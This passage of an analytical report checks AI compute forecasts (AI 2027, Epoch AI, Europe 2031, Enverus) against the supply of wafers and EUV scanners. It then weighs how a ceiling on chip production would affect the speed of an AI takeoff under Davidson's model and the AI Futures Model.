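### AI 2027's slowdown after 2027

Romeo Dean's compute supplement to AI 2027, published in April 2025, is more explicit about wafers. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate combines yearly growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in the total area of AI chips produced.

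The 1.65 comes from packaging and HBM. Dean thought manufacturers would double their capacity for both each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make. He divided by 1.2 to allow for this. The supply of wafers for AI would have to grow at the same rate, and a summary figure in AI 2027 splits that growth into a 1.1-fold increase in wafer production and a 1.5-fold increase in AI's share of it. Nearly all of the extra AI wafers would therefore be diverted from other products.

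Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, and cited reports that these lines sometimes ran at only 70 percent of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of the existing capacity by 2027. Four doublings from 3 percent actually give 48 percent, but the share would be only 27 percent if capacity grew 15 percent a year, as he expected. He concluded that wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production for three years.

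After 2027, he expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. With the same efficiency gains, growth in new compute would fall from 2.2x to 1.7x a year.

Dean doesn't show how he arrived at 1.25, and his section on chip production doesn't count scanners. Still, the number agrees fairly well with the scanner calculation. With the middle values used earlier for scanners, exposures and AI's share, the number of AI wafers could grow by a factor of 1.40 a year to 2030, or 1.19 if AI's share stays constant.

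### How the forecast did in 2025 and 2026

The next table compares Dean's figures with later estimates. Its figure for the stock at the end of 2026 is Epoch AI's count from January multiplied by 2.5.

| | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | over 15 million |
| Stock of AI compute, end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 40 million | 38 million or more |
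| AI data-centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| AI data-centre power, end of 2026 | 29 GW | 50 GW or more |
| AI share of advanced wafers, 2025 | about 7% | about 10% |

The compute figures were very good for a forecast made in early 2025, but the power figures were too low by about half. Dean assumed that an H100-equivalent would need 750 watts of data-centre power in 2025, including cooling. A GB200 needs 826 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, and an H100 needs 1,453, so a stock that included many H100s couldn't have averaged 750.

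Epoch AI also underestimated how much power AI data centres would need. *AI in 2030* forecast that they would use 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, or roughly 45 gigawatts on average. They already had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026, and Patel expected the United States alone to add another 20 gigawatts that year.

Dean was wrong about wafers for two reasons. AI's share rose faster than the 1.5 times a year in the model, and Dean treated N5 and N3 as one pool, in which AI would still have a small share. Most new accelerators needed N3, and N3 wafers were already scarce in 2026. A calculation for all advanced wafers can therefore show spare capacity while the node in most demand is sold out. Scanner ceilings have the same problem because they treat all EUV exposures as interchangeable.

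This shortage hasn't yet reduced total growth to anything like Dean's post-2027 rate.

### From 435 gigawatts to 300

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also extended its compute forecast beyond 2027. Europe 2031, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues about Europe's position in AI, cites the group's 2025 spreadsheet for a total of 435 gigawatts in 2030.

That number is hard to reconcile with the slowdown that Dean described. In his table, AI data-centre power rises by 33 gigawatts in 2027, to 62 gigawatts. Power per unit of chip area also rises, by about 15 percent between 2026 and 2027. The next table extends both growth rates for chip production to 2030, with and without further increases in power per unit of area.

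| Growth in chip production after 2027 | Total in 2030, power per area constant | Total in 2030, power per area up 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times a year | 219 GW | 276 GW |
| 1.65 times a year | 354 GW | 469 GW |

The project's 2030 total of 435 gigawatts fits the second row, so it seems to leave out most of the wafer limit described in the project's text.

The number of scanners is another reason to doubt it. Dividing the number Patel expects at the start of each year by 3.5 implies that factories could make 580 to 650 gigawatts of chips from 2026 through 2030. For AI to grow from 30 gigawatts to 435, it would need 62 to 70 percent of that capacity, even if no chips were retired. AI's share was probably below a third in 2026, so to average that much over the five years, it would have to rise to nearly all of the capacity by 2030.

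The group has reportedly lowered its forecast to 300 gigawatts in 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 gives this figure and credits it to a forthcoming AI Futures Project scenario. A total of 300 gigawatts would need 41 to 46 percent of the scanners' capacity over the same period, which is much easier to believe. That total is also only a little above the totals that Dean's 1.25 would give.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. It comes with a supplement on compute, but in the scenario the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, so the compute path after that date does not forecast what chipmakers would produce without such a deal. The 300-gigawatt figure is therefore still second-hand, and it is unclear how much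 of the reduction the group attributes to scanners.

### Europe 2031's check against scanners

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031. It says growth has already slowed from 3.4 times a year to about 2.2, and expects it to fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV lithography machines.

The draft extends the AI Futures Project's figure of 300 gigawatts for 2030 by one year with a logistic curve, which gives 373 gigawatts, or growth of 1.24 times. So the 1.25 comes from the shape of the curve, not from a count of scanners. A logistic curve also levels off at a fixed maximum, but scanners don't impose one. New compute per year can keep rising as long as ASML delivers more machines than chipmakers retire.

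The 1.25 in Europe 2031 is growth in the total power of all chips in use, while Dean's 1.25 is growth in the area of chips produced each year.

Europe 2031 makes its compute forecast first and then checks it against the supply of EUV scanners. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031 and calculates that these could produce a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The yearly ceilings calculated earlier from Patel's delivery figures rise from 71–86 gigawatts in 2026 to 194–209 in 2031, and add up to nearly the same total, 776 to 862 gigawatts.

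The arithmetic is therefore sound if the period includes all of 2031. Using the scanners in place at the start of each year is also a sensible way to allow for installation time. ASML's newer delivery plans would raise the middle of the range by about 4 percent.

Europe 2031 then assumes that half of the capacity goes to AI, which leaves 390 to 430 gigawatts, and describes its forecast as within this "conservative upper bound". The comparison isn't quite right, because the forecast is for the total stock, while the bound covers only new production. About 30 gigawatts existed before 2026, so reaching the forecast takes less new production. But some chips will wear out or become obsolete before the end of 2031, and factories will have to replace them.

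The next table shows how much production the forecast requires under different chip lifespans. It assumes that the stock grows by 36 gigawatts in 2026, a factor of 2.2, and by 46 gigawatts in 2027.

| How long chips stay in use | Production needed, 2026–2031 | Share of 780–870 GW |
|---|---|---|
| No retirements | 343 GW | 39–44% |
| Six years | 373 GW | 43–48% |
| Five years | 409 GW | 47–52% |
| Four years | about 455 GW | 52–58% |

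With lifespans of five or six years, the forecast needs about half of the world's EUV capacity over the whole period, which is the share it assumes. With a four-year lifespan, it needs more than half.

It is doubtful that AI will get that much. Half may be a fair guess for 2031, but it is too high as an average if AI starts well below it. If AI's share rose by five percentage points a year, from 25 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2031, it would average about 40 percent. The scanners could then produce about 330 gigawatts of chips, less than every row in the table. If the average were the 30 percent that Enverus expects for 2030, they could produce only 234 to 261 gigawatts.

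China's domestic chip production makes the test easier to pass. Europe 2031 expects China to own about 15 percent of the world's compute in 2031, or 56 gigawatts. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so they make AI chips with DUV, and these chips use little of the EUV capacity in the calculation. If all 56 gigawatts were made in China, EUV factories would need to produce only 317 gigawatts, assuming a six-year lifespan, and 330 would be just enough. China also imports chips, so the true reduction is smaller.

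A cumulative total can also hide problems in single years, because idle scanner time in 2026 can't be used to print wafers in 2031. At Patel's ratio, adding 36 gigawatts in 2026 would take 126 scanners, or 46 percent of the 275 in place at the start of the year. That is well above the 23 to 30 percent estimated earlier for AI's share. Chips made on N5 need fewer exposures than Rubin, which may explain part of the difference. In 2031, adding 73 gigawatts and replacing the 36 from 2026 would take 54 percent of about 705 scanners.

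So 370 gigawatts is possible, but with little margin. AI's share would have to rise quickly, chips would have to stay in use for at least five years, and nothing else in the supply chain could run short for long. A gigawatt could well need fewer N3 wafers than Patel's ratio implies, which would leave more margin.

### Which forecasts depend on scanners

| Forecast | What sets the growth rate | Role of wafers or scanners |
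|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Plans for packaging and memory, better chips | Not named as a limit |
| AI 2027 | Packaging and memory until 2027 | Wafers slow chip production afterwards |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Past trends | Chip shortages could break the trend |
| Europe 2031 | The AI Futures Project's total and a logistic curve | Scanners test the result |
| Enverus | New scanners and AI's share of exposures | Scanners largely set the result |

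If ASML announced that it would deliver twice as many scanners, only Enverus's forecast would change directly. Europe 2031 would still predict 370 gigawatts, but that total would be further below the ceiling. Its agreement with Patel's ceiling is weak evidence for the forecast, because many other totals below 390 gigawatts would also fit.

Enverus's approach is easier to check because Haubert describes five signals to follow every quarter, from orders for EUV machines to the use of packaging lines. In the version carried by EnergyNow (2026), Kearl says the question each quarter is whether new tools and components arrive fast enough to increase output for AI.

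Enverus's result is far lower than the others. Steady growth from 1.2 gigawatts of chips in 2023 to 25 in 2030 adds up to about 69 gigawatts over the eight years. If Enverus counts only the chips' rated power, these chips would need about 140 gigawatts of data centre capacity, still less than half of the AI Futures Project's reported 300. The result is lower mainly because Enverus expects AI's share of exposures to stop rising at 30 percent, while the larger forecasts require a much higher share.

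Forecasts in gigawatts can also change for reasons unrelated to chip supply. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Patel's firm cut its forecasts of accelerator spending for 2028 to 2030 by 28 to 41 percent. The newsletter attributes the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at AI labs and tighter financing. Most of the cut came from lower prices, so the firm reduced its forecast of chip area by much less than its forecast of spending.

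It also cut expected power demand by about a third, and 60 percent of the reduction for 2030 came from a lower estimate of how much power future chips will draw. That change alone would lower a gigawatt forecast by about a fifth, even with the same number of scanners making the same number of chips. It would reduce the central ceiling for 2030 from 68 gigawatts to about 54.

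## What the ceilings mean for the speed of an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing some of people's cognitive work to doing all of it, or to far surpassing people at it. Its speed is the time between two such milestones, which forecasters choose differently. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts later, when AI fully automates coding at a leading AI company, and ends at superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A three-year takeoff therefore means something different in each model.

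### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own development in three ways. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce more capable AI on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build factories and tools, which make more chips.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought, separates these loops. A "software intelligence explosion" needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion adds chip production. The loops' delays get longer in that order. Forethought's software explosion assumes no growth in hardware, so a limit on new chips can't rule it out.

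A scanner ceiling directly limits the chip-production loop because it caps the number of new wafers, but it does not reduce the number of chips already running in data centres.

A ceiling on chip production partly limits the chip-design loop, because a better design adds no compute until a factory prints it on new wafers. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows 1.7 times in a year, so new chips add 0.7 for every 1.0 already running. If AI doubled the compute from each new wafer, the new chips would add 1.4, and the stock would reach 2.4, which is 41 percent more than it would have been. AI 2027 forecast much less than a doubling, partly because it assumed AI companies would use most of their automated researchers for other work. It put new chips in 2027 at 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend.

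The ceiling would rise if AI and robots could build scanners, mirrors and factories much faster than people do. Davidson expects AI to raise the output of existing chip factories and speed up the construction of new ones some years before it can do every cognitive task.

### How much slower compute would grow

AI 2027 forecasts that new compute will grow about 1.7 times a year after 2027 (1.25 for chip production times 1.35 for chip efficiency), which doubles it every 16 months. At the 2.25 times a year it forecasts through 2027, new compute would double every 10 months. The other two rows use growth rates calculated earlier for the scanner ceiling.

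| Growth per year | Doubling time | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times (AI 2027, to the end of 2027) | 10 months | 11.4 times |
| 1.9 times (ceiling to 2030, AI share rising) | 13 months | 6.9 times |
| 1.7 times (AI 2027, after 2027) | 16 months | 4.8 times |
| 1.5 times (ceiling in 2031, AI share constant) | 21 months | 3.4 times |

At the slower of AI 2027's two rates, growing 11.4 times takes four years and eight months instead of three years.

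These rates apply to yearly production. Growth in the stock of chips in use slows more gradually. If production had been growing by a factor of 2.25 a year and then slowed to 1.7, the stock would still grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year and 1.8 in each of the next two, assuming no retirements. After three years it would be 6.2 times as large. A takeoff depends on the stock, so 6.2 is the better figure to compare with 11.4.

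### Davidson's model and its assumptions about hardware

Davidson's 2023 model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The physical compute in the largest training run is the number of dollars spent on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform a fifth of them, but Davidson thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

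For hardware, Davidson assumed that the world's spending on computation would double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. Davidson based this on growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. The number of operations a dollar buys would also double about every three years at first. Together these give growth of about 1.6 times a year, slightly below AI 2027's rate after 2027. This is roughly the growth that a scanner ceiling would allow, although Davidson's estimate did not use data on scanner supply.

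The largest training run could grow faster than that for a while, because developers could give it a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson guessed that this share would roughly triple each year until it reached a cap. After that, the run's effective compute would grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the rising share covered one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three would take about eight years.

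Chip spending contributes only 0.1 of the 0.4. If it stopped growing, the takeoff would take ten years instead of eight. This calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. When Davidson included it, the best-guess takeoff shortened to five years, and the median over thousands of simulations with varied assumptions was about three years. Growth in chip spending isn't among the seven assumptions Davidson found most important for takeoff speed.

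According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed in his model. With newer data, the model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's own median in 2023 was 2043.

### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The main argument that a chip shortage would slow the software loop is that experiments need chips. To find out whether a new algorithm works, a company has to train models with it. If AI supplied a million researchers overnight, they would still have to share the same chips, and most of them might have to wait to run their tests.

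How much a ceiling on chip production would slow an AI takeoff depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it from data on leading AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are good substitutes, so AI could keep accelerating without more chips. The alternative model assumes that experiments get larger as the best AI systems do, and its elasticity is close to zero, so more researchers would achieve little without proportionally more compute. The data on research compute and wages are thin, so the paper is stronger evidence that the assumption about experiment size matters than that either answer is right.

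Other recent models treat compute limits differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, running the AI researchers, and training as separate possible bottlenecks, and the last three require compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so it describes when AI can replace human researchers but not whether a chip shortage would hold back the AI researchers.

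The counterargument is that software can keep improving on fixed hardware. Researchers can find algorithms that need less computation, choose their experiments better, and work on questions that take little computing power to test. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards such research, which would make takeoff faster than the group's model predicts.

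How much a ceiling on chip production would slow AI progress depends on whether algorithmic progress also requires more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5 each year. If that continued regardless of hardware, slowing hardware growth from 2.25 to 1.7 times a year would reduce the growth of effective compute from 7.9 to 5.9 times a year. Progress measured in orders of magnitude would slow by only 14 percent. But the paper assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The same hardware slowdown would then slow progress by 35 percent.

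There is also a limit on how quickly a company can use its own discoveries. A new algorithm improves a model only when the company spends computation on training with it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post based on the AI Futures Model, builds this in:

yearly increase in effective compute = training operations per year × current software efficiency

In this model, better software makes future training more valuable but doesn't improve past training. If the number of training operations per year stays fixed, effective compute still grows, at a rate that approaches the growth rate of software efficiency. AI progress can therefore continue on fixed hardware, at a pace that depends on software research.

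The post estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and training would go through takeoff about six times as slowly, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. The reasoning behind this leads to a general formula. If compute falls by a factor of k, then:

slowdown = k^((α + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Here α measures how strongly research effort depends on experiment compute, and β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The slowdown approaches k if β is very large, and comes only from the loss of research effort if β is zero. The sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78.

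With that exponent, the smaller amount of compute in the earlier example would slow a takeoff moderately. If a company had 6.2 times its starting compute after three years instead of 11.4 times, and its compute stayed fixed from then on, its takeoff would take about 1.6 times as long, or about 19 months instead of one year. The estimate of α comes from a poll of AI researchers. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software improves today.

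### What the AI Futures Model assumes about compute

The AI Futures Model takes the leading AI company's compute as an input that follows a set path, and doesn't count wafers or scanners. A tighter scanner ceiling would therefore change the model's results only if its developers changed that path. They name chip production, investment and energy among the reasons compute growth may slow.

Compute still matters a lot in the model. The December 2025 version put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous model did. Slower projected growth in compute and in the number of human researchers accounts for about one of those years, and including experiment compute accounts for about another.

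After AI automates coding, the model's results depend heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38 percent of simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before if only taste improved. The model's takeoffs range from a few months to cases in which the software feedback loop dies out and superintelligence requires more compute. A scanner ceiling could greatly delay superintelligence in those cases, but would barely affect a takeoff that lasts months.

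The group's August 2026 update to the model, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added the time needed to train models with new algorithms, which slows takeoff somewhat. It did not change the path for compute, although Halstead's forecast for spending on AI data centres is now higher than it was in December.

The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Halstead thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. To allow for this, Halstead randomly capped the length of each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in December, which raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43 to 60 percent. Lifland also suggested that even one year might be enough for hardware automation to make a substantial difference.

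The evidence on scanners favors the longer of these periods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years. To raise chip output much within a year, AI would have to shorten both that time and the months needed to install a scanner and finish a wafer. It could more plausibly help chipmakers get more exposures from the scanners they already have.

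### How leading companies can outgrow the ceiling

A takeoff would probably begin inside one or two companies, and their compute can grow faster than the world's total if their share of that total rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the share is probably still below half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other services.

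OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt. The exact rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's later work on individual companies gives two estimates for 2025. Based on OpenAI's electricity use, its computing power grew 4.5-fold, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The estimate from its cloud spending is 3.2-fold, from 506,000 to 1.64 million. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled that year, so on the lower estimate OpenAI's share barely grew.

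A company can also gain compute without any new chips being made. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, a competitor. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total.

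A scanner ceiling would bring that point closer. If the world's stock of AI compute grew only 1.7 times a year and the two companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, their share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about 19 months. Even 80 percent looks hard to reach, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their own products.

The change would also be sharper for these companies than for the industry. Compute that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Once their share stopped rising, their compute would grow only as fast as everyone else's, doubling every 16 months at the slower rate in the example. AI 2027's leading company is in a similar position. Its compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027, including a factor of 1.5 from its rising share. With the same gain in share but slower chip production, its compute would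 grow by a factor of 2.5 a year.

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when this happens, because chips would keep improving and companies could still do research with the compute they had. But continued fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

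### Before 2028 or in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project's three forecasters disagree about when AI will fully automate coding, which is when takeoff starts in their model. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
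| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

If Kokotajlo's median is right and takeoff is fast, it will run almost entirely on chips that factories have already made or are about to make. A sudden doubling of ASML's output would come too late to help. The same is true of AI 2027's scenario, in which the leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its compute by the end of 2027. The limits on such a takeoff are how many chips the company can get and how it divides them between experiments, training and customers.

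The scanner ceiling is most likely to slow a takeoff that starts around 2029 or 2030. Dylan Patel expects scanners to be the main shortage by then, and in Epoch AI's illustration the leading companies would also have used up much of their room to gain share. If the software loop were weak, AI progress would depend on hardware when both sources of extra compute, chip production and the leading companies' rising share, were slowing.

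The ceiling would slow a takeoff in the 2030s less than its growth rate suggests. If compute grows 1.7 times a year, a takeoff in 2033 would start with about 14 times as much compute as one in 2028. Kokotajlo has suggested that a late takeoff might therefore be extremely fast, although the AI Futures Model tends to link later dates with slower takeoffs. The effects of ASML's current expansion will also have accumulated by 2033, so AI 2027's wafer growth factor of 1.25 may no longer be a good guide.

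Funding could limit the growth of compute before the supply of scanners does. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training a language model, would take until about 2050. Building more scanners would then not speed up a takeoff.
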